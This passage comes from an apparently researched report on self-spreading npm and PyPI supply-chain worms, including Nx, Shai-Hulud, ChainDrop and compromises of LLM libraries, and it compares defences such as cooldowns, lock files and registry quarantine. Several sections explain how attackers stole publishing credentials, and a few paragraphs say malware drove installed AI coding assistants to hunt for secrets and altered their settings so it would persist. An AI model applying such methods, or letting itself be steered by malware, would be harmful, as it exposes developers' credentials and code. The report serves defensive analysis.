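### How a worm gets from one package to the next

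The cycle starts when a developer's computer or a CI machine installs a poisoned release and runs the malware in it. The malware searches the machine for credentials. If it finds one that can publish packages, it publishes poisoned versions of other packages that the same account maintains. Other machines install those releases, and the cycle repeats. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) points out that the attacker has nothing left to do after the first infection.

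Unlike an ordinary intruder, a package worm doesn't have to move through a company's network from machine to machine, because the stolen credentials already give access to other systems. This explanation comes from IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), which describes the work of the incident-response firm Sygnia.

An outbreak grows if each infected publisher infects, on average, more than one other. Suppose 10,000 machines install a publisher's poisoned packages before the registry removes them, and one machine in 5,000 holds a usable publishing credential. Each infected publisher then infects two others on average. If the registry removes the packages after 2,500 installations, the average falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. Even a shrinking outbreak can do serious damage, because the malware also steals credentials unrelated to publishing.

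### Nx, August 2025

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, is installed about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of eight of its npm packages. *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, describes how the attacker hid commands in the title of a pull request. One of Nx's workflows ran them, much as Ultralytics' workflow had run commands hidden in a branch name. The attacker then used the project's publishing workflow to steal a long-lived npm token. According to BeyondMachines, Nx had introduced the flaw five days earlier.

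The malicious versions were available for about four hours. They had no provenance, so the maintainers knew they had not come from the project's pipeline, but npm installed them anyway.

The malware posted stolen data in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. BeyondMachines cites Wiz's count of about 20,000 leaked files and more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens. On 28 August, after npm had removed the packages, attackers began using the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. They continued for roughly 48 hours and exposed thousands of repositories.

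The malware also tried to use AI coding tools already installed on victims' computers. Strumpflohner names Claude and Gemini, and Wiz's *s1ngularity* adds Amazon's Q. Wiz says the tools helped search for anything worth stealing. Such tools can often read a developer's files, which makes them convenient for this. But the malware also scanned for secrets itself, and neither account shows how much more the AI tools found.

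Nx's malware was not a worm. It collected credentials but did not use them to publish more poisoned packages.

### The Shai-Hulud waves of September and November 2025

The first major npm worm appeared less than three weeks later. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) says that Socket disclosed it on 15 September. It became known as Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in *Dune*. It began with @ctrl/tinycolor, a package for handling colours, and later reached packages published by the security company CrowdStrike. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) says that the malware spread further by logging in to npm as the compromised developer.

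Official counts of the compromised packages differ. On 23 September, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported more than 180, while *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported more than 500. The higher figure probably counts versions, since other reporting put the total at 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. In its early analysis, Trend Micro had not detected the worm on any customer's system. This covers only one company's customers, but it suggests that many packages can be compromised without many machines being infected.

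A second version of the worm appeared on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. The worm tried to infect up to 100 packages for each npm account it took over. The last infected release that Datadog saw appeared at 18:00 UTC the same day, which may mean that npm had found a way to block new ones.

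GitGuardian found signs that the attackers had done a test run three days before the outbreak. It also found that they had fixed a weakness in the September version, which sent secrets from CI systems to a web address that soon reached its usage limit. The November version instead posted the secrets in public GitHub repositories that it created with stolen credentials.

Because those repositories were public, researchers could measure the theft unusually well. GitGuardian examined 20,649 of them, and each step of its analysis reduced the total:

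| What GitGuardian counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Secrets reported by the malware's own scanner, including repeats | 8.3 million |
| Different secrets among them | 339,000 |
| Different secrets after GitGuardian removed false matches and searched again | 33,185 |
| Secrets that still worked when GitGuardian tested them | 3,760 |

Many of the false matches came from one of the malware's own files. Some owners had probably replaced their secrets before GitGuardian's test, so more than 3,760 likely worked at the time of the theft. Even so, the headline figure of 400,000 stolen secrets in IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* is a poor measure of the harm, because a scanning tool could verify only about 10,000, according to the same article.

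Datadog counted more than 500 GitHub users and 150 organisations as victims, but it treats this as a minimum because some victims' data appeared under other people's accounts. When the worm found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it searched for another victim's leaked token and used that person's account to post the data. If the worm could neither send out data nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files.

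### Mini Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop, 2026

According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, a campaign that its operators call "Mini Shai-Hulud" began on 29 April 2026 and hit npm packages related to the business-software company SAP. Socket suspects that TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack in March, is responsible.

On 11 May the campaign reached TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attacker got in through a `pull_request_target` workflow and a poisoned cache, as at Ultralytics, but then took the short-lived identity token used for trusted publishing from the build machine's memory. TanStack's post-mortem, copied on traeai, says nobody stole an npm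 token. Trusted publishing worked as designed, but the malware needed the identity token for only a few minutes.

The malware also broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, according to devtake. The malicious versions still reached npm, with valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's release workflow, as Borecraft (2026) points out. TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders. It could not remove the versions immediately because npm does not let maintainers unpublish a version that other packages depend on, so people could still download them for hours. The rule protects users from packages disappearing, but it also makes widely used packages harder to withdraw.

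Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* puts the final total at more than 170 packages across npm and PyPI. A smaller outbreak, IronWorm, followed in June. Daily Security Review's *IronWorm Rust Malware Hits 36 npm Packages in Supply Chain Attack* traces all 36 affected packages to one npm account and advises victims to replace their OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

ChainDrop, a larger attack, began on 4 August with keyv, a library for storing data. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious files to the main branch and immediately made a release. The project's own workflow published the release with valid provenance. Comparing the package with its source could expose the Ultralytics attack, because the malicious code was missing from the repository, but the keyv package would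 have matched.

*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security firm StepSecurity, reports that the ChainDrop worm poisoned 444 packages and produced 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. The worm had reached packages from companies including Deliveroo, Qlik, Picsart and ServiceTitan within two hours, according to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*.

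ChainDrop ran through an install script, although npm 12, released the month before, blocks such scripts by default. It presumably spread through machines that had an older version of npm, used another installer or had already approved scripts for the package. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites research showing that only 2.2 per cent of npm packages have install scripts, so adding one to an established package is unusual enough to justify an automatic warning.

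The table compares how long each outbreak lasted, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Outbreak | Packages poisoned | Signs of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, 26 August 2025 | 8 | npm removed them after about 4 hours, but attackers used stolen tokens for days |
| Shai-Hulud, 15 September 2025 | About 195 | CERT/CC still described the total as growing two weeks later |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, 24 November 2025 | 796 | Datadog saw no new poisoned release after 18:00 UTC that day |
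| Mini Shai-Hulud, wave of 11 May 2026 | More than 170 | TanStack's malicious versions stayed up for hours |
| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | At least 444 | StepSecurity's count was still rising about 8½ hours after the first release |

A count can rise because researchers are still finding old releases rather than because the worm is publishing new ones, so the last column shows only roughly how fast each response was.

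Cleanup has to continue after the packages are removed. Sygnia's responders found that some victims used their own poisoned packages internally, so a rebuilt system could be reinfected as soon as it installed them. These companies have to rebuild from sources they know to be clean. Old malware can also return. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. npm's malware scanning had missed the payload even though researchers had already documented it.

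### Worms and thefts in LLM packages

The May 2026 wave reached the official software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to call models from the French company Mistral. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) found malicious versions of the SDK first on npm and then on PyPI.

Mistral (2026) confirms that a worm from the TanStack compromise led to the releases and that one developer's device was involved. Mistral found no effect on its wider infrastructure. An earlier list of attacks on Python packages gave cache poisoning as the method used against mistralai, but cache poisoning fits the original break-in at TanStack better than it fits Mistral's findings.

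The worm published nine malicious versions across three npm packages, and one malicious version of mistralai on PyPI. The npm and PyPI versions were each available for about three hours. The npm versions could not run their malicious code because it referred to a file that did not exist. The malicious code in the PyPI version ran only on Linux, where it began collecting credentials in the background as soon as a program imported the library. This limit probably protected many laptops but few of the machines with the most valuable keys, because servers and CI machines usually run Linux.

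Mistral appears to be the only model provider whose official SDK a worm has compromised so far, though lists of the affected packages vary. Borecraft's list for the wave that hit Mistral's SDK also includes Guardrails AI's library, which checks models' output.

On 28 August 2026, Endor Labs reported a worm that could publish to PyPI as well as npm and RubyGems, Ruby's package registry. Its report, *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, describes a malicious release of a JavaScript code generator. The release had valid npm provenance. PyPI was a new target for this worm, but worm-related malware had already reached the registry in May, in the Mistral case. The addition matters for LLM software because most of its shared packages, including LiteLLM, langchain-core and tiktoken, are on PyPI. A Python project with no JavaScript in its published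 package can still be exposed if a maintainer also uses npm on the computer they use for the project.

In September, attackers compromised MemOS, a memory framework from MemTensor that lets LLMs and agents use information from earlier sessions. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) identifies two affected packages: MemoryOS on PyPI and a plugin on npm. Both installed programs that stole developers' secrets. Such thefts can supply credentials for a later outbreak, but they do not show that the malware spread by itself. The case does show that having separate registries gives little protection when one organisation publishes on both.

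In October, a worm took over the official npm package of Tensorlake, a company that makes data-processing tools for AI applications. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, warns that revoking a stolen key could trigger the deletion of the victim's files. Victims therefore needed to isolate the infected machine before revoking stolen credentials, instead of revoking them immediately as is usually advised.

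Worms have also made more use of AI coding tools since Nx. The May worm changed the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code so that opening an infected project ran the malware again, even after the developer had removed the npm package. ChainDrop did the same and also changed the settings of GitHub Copilot, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report. A later version looks for credentials in 469 places, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The Russian report counted more than 140 for ChainDrop.

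### Axios, 31 March 2026: no worm needed

An attack can expose a large number of users without spreading from package to package, so the number of poisoned packages is a poor measure of its reach. Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that was backdoored on npm, has about 101 million weekly downloads. Published figures range from more than 40 million, in Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026), to more than 300 million, in Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. Even the lowest figure is twice the combined total for the 796 packages that Shai-Hulud 2.0 poisoned.

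The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, quotes Saayman's account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace with what were probably fake staff profiles. They then arranged a video meeting, where Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. The update Saayman installed was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere.

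With Saayman's npm credentials, the attackers published one malicious version at 00:21 UTC and another at about 01:00. The malware was in a new dependency they had created to carry it. According to Phoenix Security, they published directly, bypassing the project's signed release pipeline. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* puts the first confirmed infection at 89 seconds after publication. Users reported the problem on GitHub, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another contributor then contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

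Techzine attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. Saayman is more cautious, saying that the approach "mimics" methods Google had documented for that group. Other attackers could copy those methods, so the resemblance alone does not prove who was responsible. Datadog Security Labs concluded with reasonable confidence that the attack was unrelated to TeamPCP's campaign against Trivy and LiteLLM earlier that month, because the methods differed.

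### Do worms follow dependencies or shared maintainers?

Most of the compromised packages in an outbreak tend to come from a few publishers. In the May wave, Borecraft counted 42 packages from TanStack, about 65 from the automation company UiPath and about 20 under the name squawk. Together, these make up about three quarters of the roughly 170 packages.

ChainDrop grew the same way. According to SANS, a security training institute, it went from roughly ten packages to several hundred within hours because a stolen npm token let it publish whatever the token's owner could. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* also describes the worm spreading to every other package that keyv's maintainer could publish.

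The worm poisoned only a minority of the packages that depend on keyv. The Russian report counts 1,703 such packages, so the 444 poisoned packages would make up only 26 per cent of them even if all 444 depended on keyv. Some were in fact related packages from the same maintainer.

The difference arises because a poisoned release can run wherever people install packages that depend on it, but a worm can publish new versions of those packages only after it finds a credential that allows it to.

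Dependencies still matter because the worm reaches new publishers through them. ChainDrop could spread from keyv's maintainer to an unrelated company only by reaching a machine that held that company's credentials. GitGuardian found that about 20 per cent of the machines infected in November 2025 were GitHub build machines, which had probably installed a compromised package as a dependency.

As with Trivy, a graph of published dependencies would miss some of these routes. For example, a worm on a developer's device could poison Mistral's SDK whether or not the SDK depended on TanStack. Automated copying can also spread malware without a new theft. In November 2025, a service that repackages npm releases for Maven, a registry for Java, copied a poisoned package from the analytics company PostHog. GitGuardian found no evidence that the attacker had published directly to Maven.

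Many infections probably end without poisoning another package, because most machines have no usable publishing credentials or the victim responds in time. The TanStack attack hit the monitoring company Grafana Labs, but Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

For LLM software, an account that can publish many packages is therefore a separate risk from a package that many applications use. LangChain has both, with 120 projects under one PyPI account and a widely used core package.

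## Cooldowns, lock files and quarantine

Trusted publishing and attestations did not keep malicious versions of Ultralytics, LiteLLM or keyv off the registries. Once such a release is available, the damage depends largely on how many machines install it before somebody removes it. Users can lower that number by waiting before they accept new releases or by installing only files they have already chosen, and registries can lower it by reacting faster.

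### How a cooldown works

A cooldown makes an installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age. PyPI and npm publish upload times, which the installer compares with the current time. With a three-day cooldown, a developer who installs LiteLLM on a Friday gets the newest version that was on PyPI that Tuesday.

PyPI advises developers to configure the cooldown for their whole computer, so that it applies every time they run the installer. A setting in one project would not have helped the FutureSearch engineer whose editor plugin installed the malicious LiteLLM in March 2026, because the plugin had its own environment.

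Installers added the setting within about half a year, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). The table also includes Dependabot, GitHub's service that proposes dependency updates as pull requests.

| Tool | Cooldown available since | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | September 2025 | Yes, one day since April 2026 |
| Yarn | September 2025 | Yes, one day for new projects since May 2026 |
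| Bun | October 2025 | Not as of June 2026 |
| uv | December 2025 (earlier for fixed dates) | No |
| pip | January 2026 for fixed dates, April 2026 for a number of days | No |
| npm | February 2026 | No |
| Dependabot | July 2025 | Yes, three days since July 2026 |

An installer given a fixed cutoff date, such as 1 March, ignores everything uploaded after it. This is useful for repeating an old installation, but if it is used as a defence, somebody has to keep moving the date forward. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March, pip supported only fixed cutoff dates.

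The defaults matter because many developers never change them, and they are weakest in Python, where most LLM packages are. By FutureSearch's count, pip accounted for 71 per cent of the downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8, and it still applies no cooldown unless the user sets one. Dependabot's default cooldown delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so it does not protect a CI machine that runs an unpinned `pip install` every hour.

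The default in pnpm also does not strictly block new versions. Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* lists a separate strict mode that is off by default. According to pnpm's release notes, if pnpm selects a version less than a day old while strict mode is off, it installs that version and adds it to the project's list of exceptions.

### Three days against a few hours

The first malicious Ultralytics version stayed up for 12 hours and 24 minutes, the longest of the poisoned PyPI releases described so far whose timings are public. The malicious LiteLLM releases lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes in March and 1 hour and 43 minutes in October. A one-day cooldown would have outlasted all of them, and a three-day cooldown is nearly six times as long as the Ultralytics version stayed up.

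Nesbitt reports that Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had exposure windows of under a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In one of its examples, attackers poisoned 18 npm packages through one maintainer's account in September 2025, and the malicious releases were live for about two hours.

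These surveys somewhat overstate the benefit of cooldowns, because they can include only attacks that somebody discovered. Malware that stays dormant for a month would pass a three-day cooldown, and attackers have a reason to write such malware if cooldowns become common. Waiting would also have disadvantages for them, since stolen tokens expire and researchers would have more time to read the code.

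How well a cooldown works depends on how quickly somebody finds the malware, whatever route it took to the registry. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system, but it is too pessimistic about build systems. Attackers used compromised release pipelines for the first Ultralytics wave and for LiteLLM in October, and a three-day cooldown would have blocked both.

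The age an installer uses can also be wrong. Nesbitt points out that for GitHub actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying commit, so code committed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. PyPI and npm record upload times themselves, which makes their dates more reliable.

Cooldowns also break some builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a project whose tests stopped because pnpm refused the version of caniuse-lite in its lock file, which was about four and a half hours old. Caniuse-lite was an indirect dependency of the project, and its maintainers publish a new version almost every day. LiteLLM has about two releases a day, so it could cause the same problem for anyone whose other packages require its latest version.

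### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A reader commenting under Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* argues that if everybody waits three days, the first victims will notice the attack three days later. The software developer Willison (2026) calls cooldowns "our best defense right now", but his argument also depends on an attack being "spotted by someone else".

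The usual reply is that security firms and independent researchers scan new releases as soon as they appear. They don't need the package for their own software, so they have no reason to apply a cooldown. A researcher at Upwind reported the October release of LiteLLM after 26 minutes, and trusted reporters flagged Telnyx. In November 2026 a security group found malware in two releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's orchestration framework for Python, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026).

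Ordinary users have also discovered attacks. An engineer's laptop crash led to the discovery of the malware in LiteLLM's March release, and a blocked Google Colab account was the first sign of the Ultralytics attack. If all users had been waiting, scanners would have had to find both, perhaps some hours later. That delay would still fit easily within a three-day cooldown, so the objection is serious only for malware that scanners miss and ordinary use reveals.

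It also assumes that everyone waits, which is far from true while pip and npm leave the setting off by default. People who install new releases immediately will keep acting as an early warning for the rest.

### Delayed security fixes

The other common objection is that a cooldown delays good releases as well as bad ones. When LangChain fixed the critical flaw in langchain-core on 22 December 2025, users with a three-day cooldown would not have received the fix until 25 December. If BerriAI is right about how quickly attackers with AI agents can exploit a flaw once its fix is published, three days could be long enough for an attack.

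Exemptions for known vulnerabilities address most of this concern. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot still opens security updates immediately. Dependabot also switches off a project's own pnpm or Yarn cooldown for those updates, so the installer does not block the proposed fix. When a developer uses pnpm to fix known vulnerabilities, pnpm exempts the lowest patched version of each affected package from the cooldown.

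These exemptions rely on published vulnerability advisories, so attackers can't qualify just by labelling their releases as security updates, as another Slashdot commenter suggested they would. An attacker would need to get a false advisory published or poison the version that a real advisory recommends, and either would attract more attention than an ordinary release.

But the exemptions have gaps. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that its exemption works only if a repository's maintainers have enabled security updates, which also require Dependabot's alerts and a record of the project's dependencies. The npm installer can warn developers that a cooldown is blocking a fix, according to npm's changelog, but they have to add the exception themselves. Users of pip and uv also have to override the setting by hand. If maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, all of these tools treat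 the fix as an ordinary release.

### What a lock file adds

A cooldown limits which new releases a developer can receive, whereas a lock file blocks new releases until the developer chooses to update. The lock file stores a checksum for each package file, usually SHA-256. The installer recalculates the checksum after downloading the file and stops if the two differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 value, so this check catches changes made at the registry, on a mirror or during download.

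A plain list of versions is weaker because it identifies each release only by name and version number. A developer who asks for `litellm==1.82.6` will accept whatever file the registry or mirror offers under that name and number.

Because of an error, pnpm used to accept lock file entries that had no checksum. It skipped the check and recorded a new checksum from the unverified file. Someone who could both edit the lock file and control the download could therefore have substituted a tampered package, even when the developer had told pnpm not to change the lock file. pnpm now rejects entries without a checksum.

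A checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the developer locked it. A lock file made during an exposure window therefore contains the malicious file's checksum, and every machine that uses the lock file tries to download that file. A developer's blog post, *bestest security tip for updating packages with bun*, uses the Axios attack to illustrate this risk. OpenSourceMalware warns that neither lock files nor earlier clean releases would have protected anyone who had picked up agent-framework 1.26.1 or 1.26.2.

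Once the registry removes a malicious release, fresh installations from a lock file that pins it should fail, which at least reveals the problem. But a company's internal mirror may still have a copy and keep supplying it. After an attack, developers therefore need to look for the malicious versions in their lock files and mirrors, as well as on the machines they have already set up.

A lock file protects every installation between updates, while a cooldown keeps out very new releases when the developer updates. Recent versions of pnpm also check the age of entries already in the lock file, so they can still stop an installation if a colleague's computer added a release that is too new.

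The main drawback of lock files is maintenance. When Willison ran pip's new, experimental lock command on two packages, it produced a 519-line file, and few people will read every change in a file that long. Somebody also has to keep the file up to date, or the application stays on versions with known flaws, as has happened to many users of LiteLLM 1.82.6.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, by Mozilla.ai, recommends going further and installing production software only from a private mirror of approved versions. Mozilla.ai makes a rival to LiteLLM and benefits from doubts about it, but the advice applies to any package. This approach suits companies with staff to assess releases. For a package with two new versions a day, they would have to approve a small fraction and skip the rest.

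### How PyPI quarantines a project

Users who neither wait nor lock their dependencies have to rely on the registry. PyPI can quarantine a project, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. Anyone can report a project as malware, but reports from trusted reporters count for more. When the weighted reports reach a threshold, PyPI quarantines the project automatically.

The automatic system still took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx in March 2026. It could not act until somebody reported the malware, which took almost half of that time. PyPI has not explained the delay between the first report and the quarantine. Most likely the first report was not enough to trigger the quarantine on its own, and the trusted reporters added theirs later.

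Automation therefore removed only the wait for staff, which may have been a small part of the total. PyPI could shorten the second delay by acting on a single report, but then anyone could take a popular package offline with a false report. The hundreds of apparently stolen accounts that flooded LiteLLM's GitHub report in March show that attackers can also produce reports in bulk, so PyPI has good reason to give more weight to reports from people it knows.

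PyPI receives too many new projects and releases to review individually. Users create some 700 to 800 new projects every day, not counting new versions of existing projects, which are the only place a poisoned release can appear. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or five to six a day. Even if each report concerned a different new project, that would be less than 1 per cent of the projects created. PyPI's staff can assess what other people report, but outside researchers have to do most of the searching for malware.

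PyPI closed 66 per cent of the 2025 reports within four hours and 92 per cent within 24 hours. Four hours may be fast enough for a little-known lookalike package, but at the rate of the March attack, users would have downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM about 187,000 times in that time. The figures also suggest that a three-day cooldown is safer than a one-day cooldown, because about 160 reports took longer than a day to close, not counting the time before the first report.

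Quarantine does not remove an attacker's access to the publishing account. PyPI had already quarantined agent-framework when OpenSourceMalware reported on it, but OpenSourceMalware believed the attacker could still publish.

### Closing old releases on PyPI

In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files once a release is 14 days old. The rule protects people who pin a version without a checksum. It also simplifies cleanup after an attack, because staff no longer have to work out which files in an old release are malicious.

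The proposal to stop projects from adding files to old releases dates from January 2024, but it stalled because some maintainers add support for new versions of Python to existing releases. PyPI reopened the discussion after the LiteLLM attack in March and checked how many projects the restriction would affect. Of the 15,000 most popular projects, only 56 had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, gives a wider count of 1,295 projects that had added any kind of file that late since the start of 2025. These projects can publish a new version instead.

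In the same thread, maintainers reported that the rule had unintentionally broken their tests, because PyPI also applied it to the separate site where they practise publishing and often upload the same version repeatedly.

The rule leaves a fairly large gap for packages that release often. LiteLLM publishes two releases a day, so at any time about 28 of its versions still accept new files. PyPI also tells users not to depend on the rule yet, since installers cannot check whether a release is closed.

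### npm's scans, staged releases and install scripts

Since July 2026, npm has scanned new releases for malware before anyone can install them. The scan typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm can then make the release available, hold it for human review or block it. Unlike a quarantine, the scan can stop an attack before the first download.

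Early results are mixed at best. GitHub announced the scans on 28 July, a week before the ChainDrop outbreak. Either the scans did not yet cover every package or they missed most of the worm's releases. In September, they missed the old Shai-Hulud payload when it returned. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts how much it will catch, since GitHub's existing detection leaves hundreds of malicious packages on npm every day.

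Since September, maintainers using staged publishing have also been unable to approve a version until its scan finishes. They can limit a trusted publisher to submitting versions for approval, which GitHub recommends. According to InfoQ (2026), npm's moderate changes apply automatically, but the strongest protections remain optional and adoption is uneven.

Limits on install scripts, by contrast, apply to everyone who upgrades. By default, npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts and refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address. blog.stephane-robert.info notes that pnpm had blocked the scripts by default 18 months earlier. Yarn followed in April 2026, and Bun runs only the scripts of packages on a trusted list.

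The benefit depends on what developers do when an installation fails. OpenSourceMalware expects many of them to approve the script and move on, as people do with browser permission requests. It also notes that attackers kept using automatic tasks in the code editor VS Code after Microsoft had disabled them by default.

The change does not affect most shared LLM libraries, because they are on PyPI. A cooldown would have stopped the malicious releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework regardless of how their code ran.

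### Who pays for registry security

Companies and individuals use npm and PyPI without paying per download. Microsoft, through its subsidiary GitHub, pays for npm's security work. PyPI belongs to the Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that depends partly on donations and sponsors.

Two of the foundation's staff lead its work on these attacks. Mike Fiedler is responsible for PyPI's safety and security, and Seth Larson works on security across Python. PyPI says Alpha-Omega supports both posts. Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work with money from large technology companies.

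According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Fiedler is PyPI's only full-time safety employee and handles malware reports with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. PyPI answers an average of 81,000 requests a second. The response to the next poisoned LLM library will depend partly on whether Fiedler or a volunteer is available when the reports come in, and on a grant that its funder might not renew.

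## How the attackers got in, compared across the cases

Cooldowns and quarantine limit the damage once a malicious release is public. To prevent the release, maintainers have to block one of the steps that lead to it. The table compares those steps in five attacks. It uses the TanStack compromise of May 2026 as the example of a worm because that outbreak reached Mistral's SDK.

| Attack | First weakness | Credential obtained | Publishing route | Defence already in place | Exposure window | Discovery |
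|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Workflow ran a command hidden in a branch name | Keys to the bot account and build cache; a PyPI token | Project's workflow, then direct upload | Trusted publishing, attestations | 12 h 24 min for the first version | Google blocked a user for mining; another user compared the files |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious copy of the Trivy scanner | PyPI token | Direct upload | Pinned dependencies in the official Docker image, but no trusted publishing | 2 h 32 min | Malware crashed an engineer's laptop |
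| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked master key that nobody revoked | GitHub tokens of the organisation's owner and two engineers | Official pipeline | Trusted publishing, restricted approvals, image signing | 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 34 min for images | Researcher at Upwind |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Privileged workflow and a poisoned cache | Short-lived identity token | Trusted publisher, outside the normal publishing step | Trusted publishing, attestations | Hours | Outsiders told the maintainers |
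| Axios, March 2026 | Maintainer tricked into installing a trojan | Maintainer's npm account | Direct upload | Trusted publishing | 2 h 54 min | Users reported it; a contributor contacted npm |

Trusted publishing was already in use in four of the five cases, but these attacks are unusually well documented, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers get past it. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that attackers had published 119 of 4,229 malicious versions (2.8 per cent) through a project's own trusted publisher. However, npm offered trusted publishing for only about the last 14 months of that period.

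The first known warning did not come from the project's own monitoring in any of the five cases. In March, a message about a "+35k stars github repo" also gave researchers a clue to the target, according to Boost Security. In October, Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) warned the public at 13:41 UTC, 18 minutes after PyPI quarantined the package but 39 minutes before BerriAI finished removing the Docker images.

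### Which control would have stopped each attack

The next table shows whether each control would have stopped the steps the attackers actually took. It does not cover other ways in that they might then have found. Entries with "probably" or "perhaps" are conjecture.

| Control | Ultralytics | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | TanStack | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, with no stored publishing token left | Second wave only | Yes | No | No | No |
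| No privileged workflow that handles outsiders' text or code | First wave yes, second probably | Probably, at Trivy | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt revocation of exposed or unused credentials | Second wave only | Probably, at Trivy | Yes | No | No |
| Approval by a second person, enforced by the registry | Perhaps | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Revoking credentials is the easiest of these controls, but Ultralytics, Trivy's maintainers and BerriAI each left at least one credential active after a break-in or leak.

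For Ultralytics, fixing the formatting workflow would have done more than closing the build cache, because the attacker may also have taken the PyPI token through that workflow. Giving the workflow read-only access to the repository would not have been enough. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* explains that even a read-only run of this kind can write to the cache that other workflows use.

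Trusted publishing would have removed the token that attackers used against LiteLLM in March. It is less certain that pinning Trivy would have prevented the token's theft, because accounts of the theft conflict. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM's build installed an unpinned Trivy on 24 March and lost the token. But Trivy's maintainers had withdrawn the last malicious version early on 23 March, so the theft probably happened before then. Boost Security also considers it possible that the malicious copy ran on a developer's computer, in which case pinning Trivy in CI would not have prevented the theft.

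By October LiteLLM had trusted publishing, and the attacker targeted GitHub instead. After March, Dholakia and Jaff had set four principles for the new pipeline, which were to limit what each package can access, reduce sensitive environment variables, avoid compromised packages and prevent tampering with releases. The attacker got in through an experimental agent platform outside that pipeline. Other attackers also started from GitHub accounts in 2026. ChainDrop began with a maintainer's account, and a June attack on at least 32 of Red Hat's npm packages began with an employee's, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

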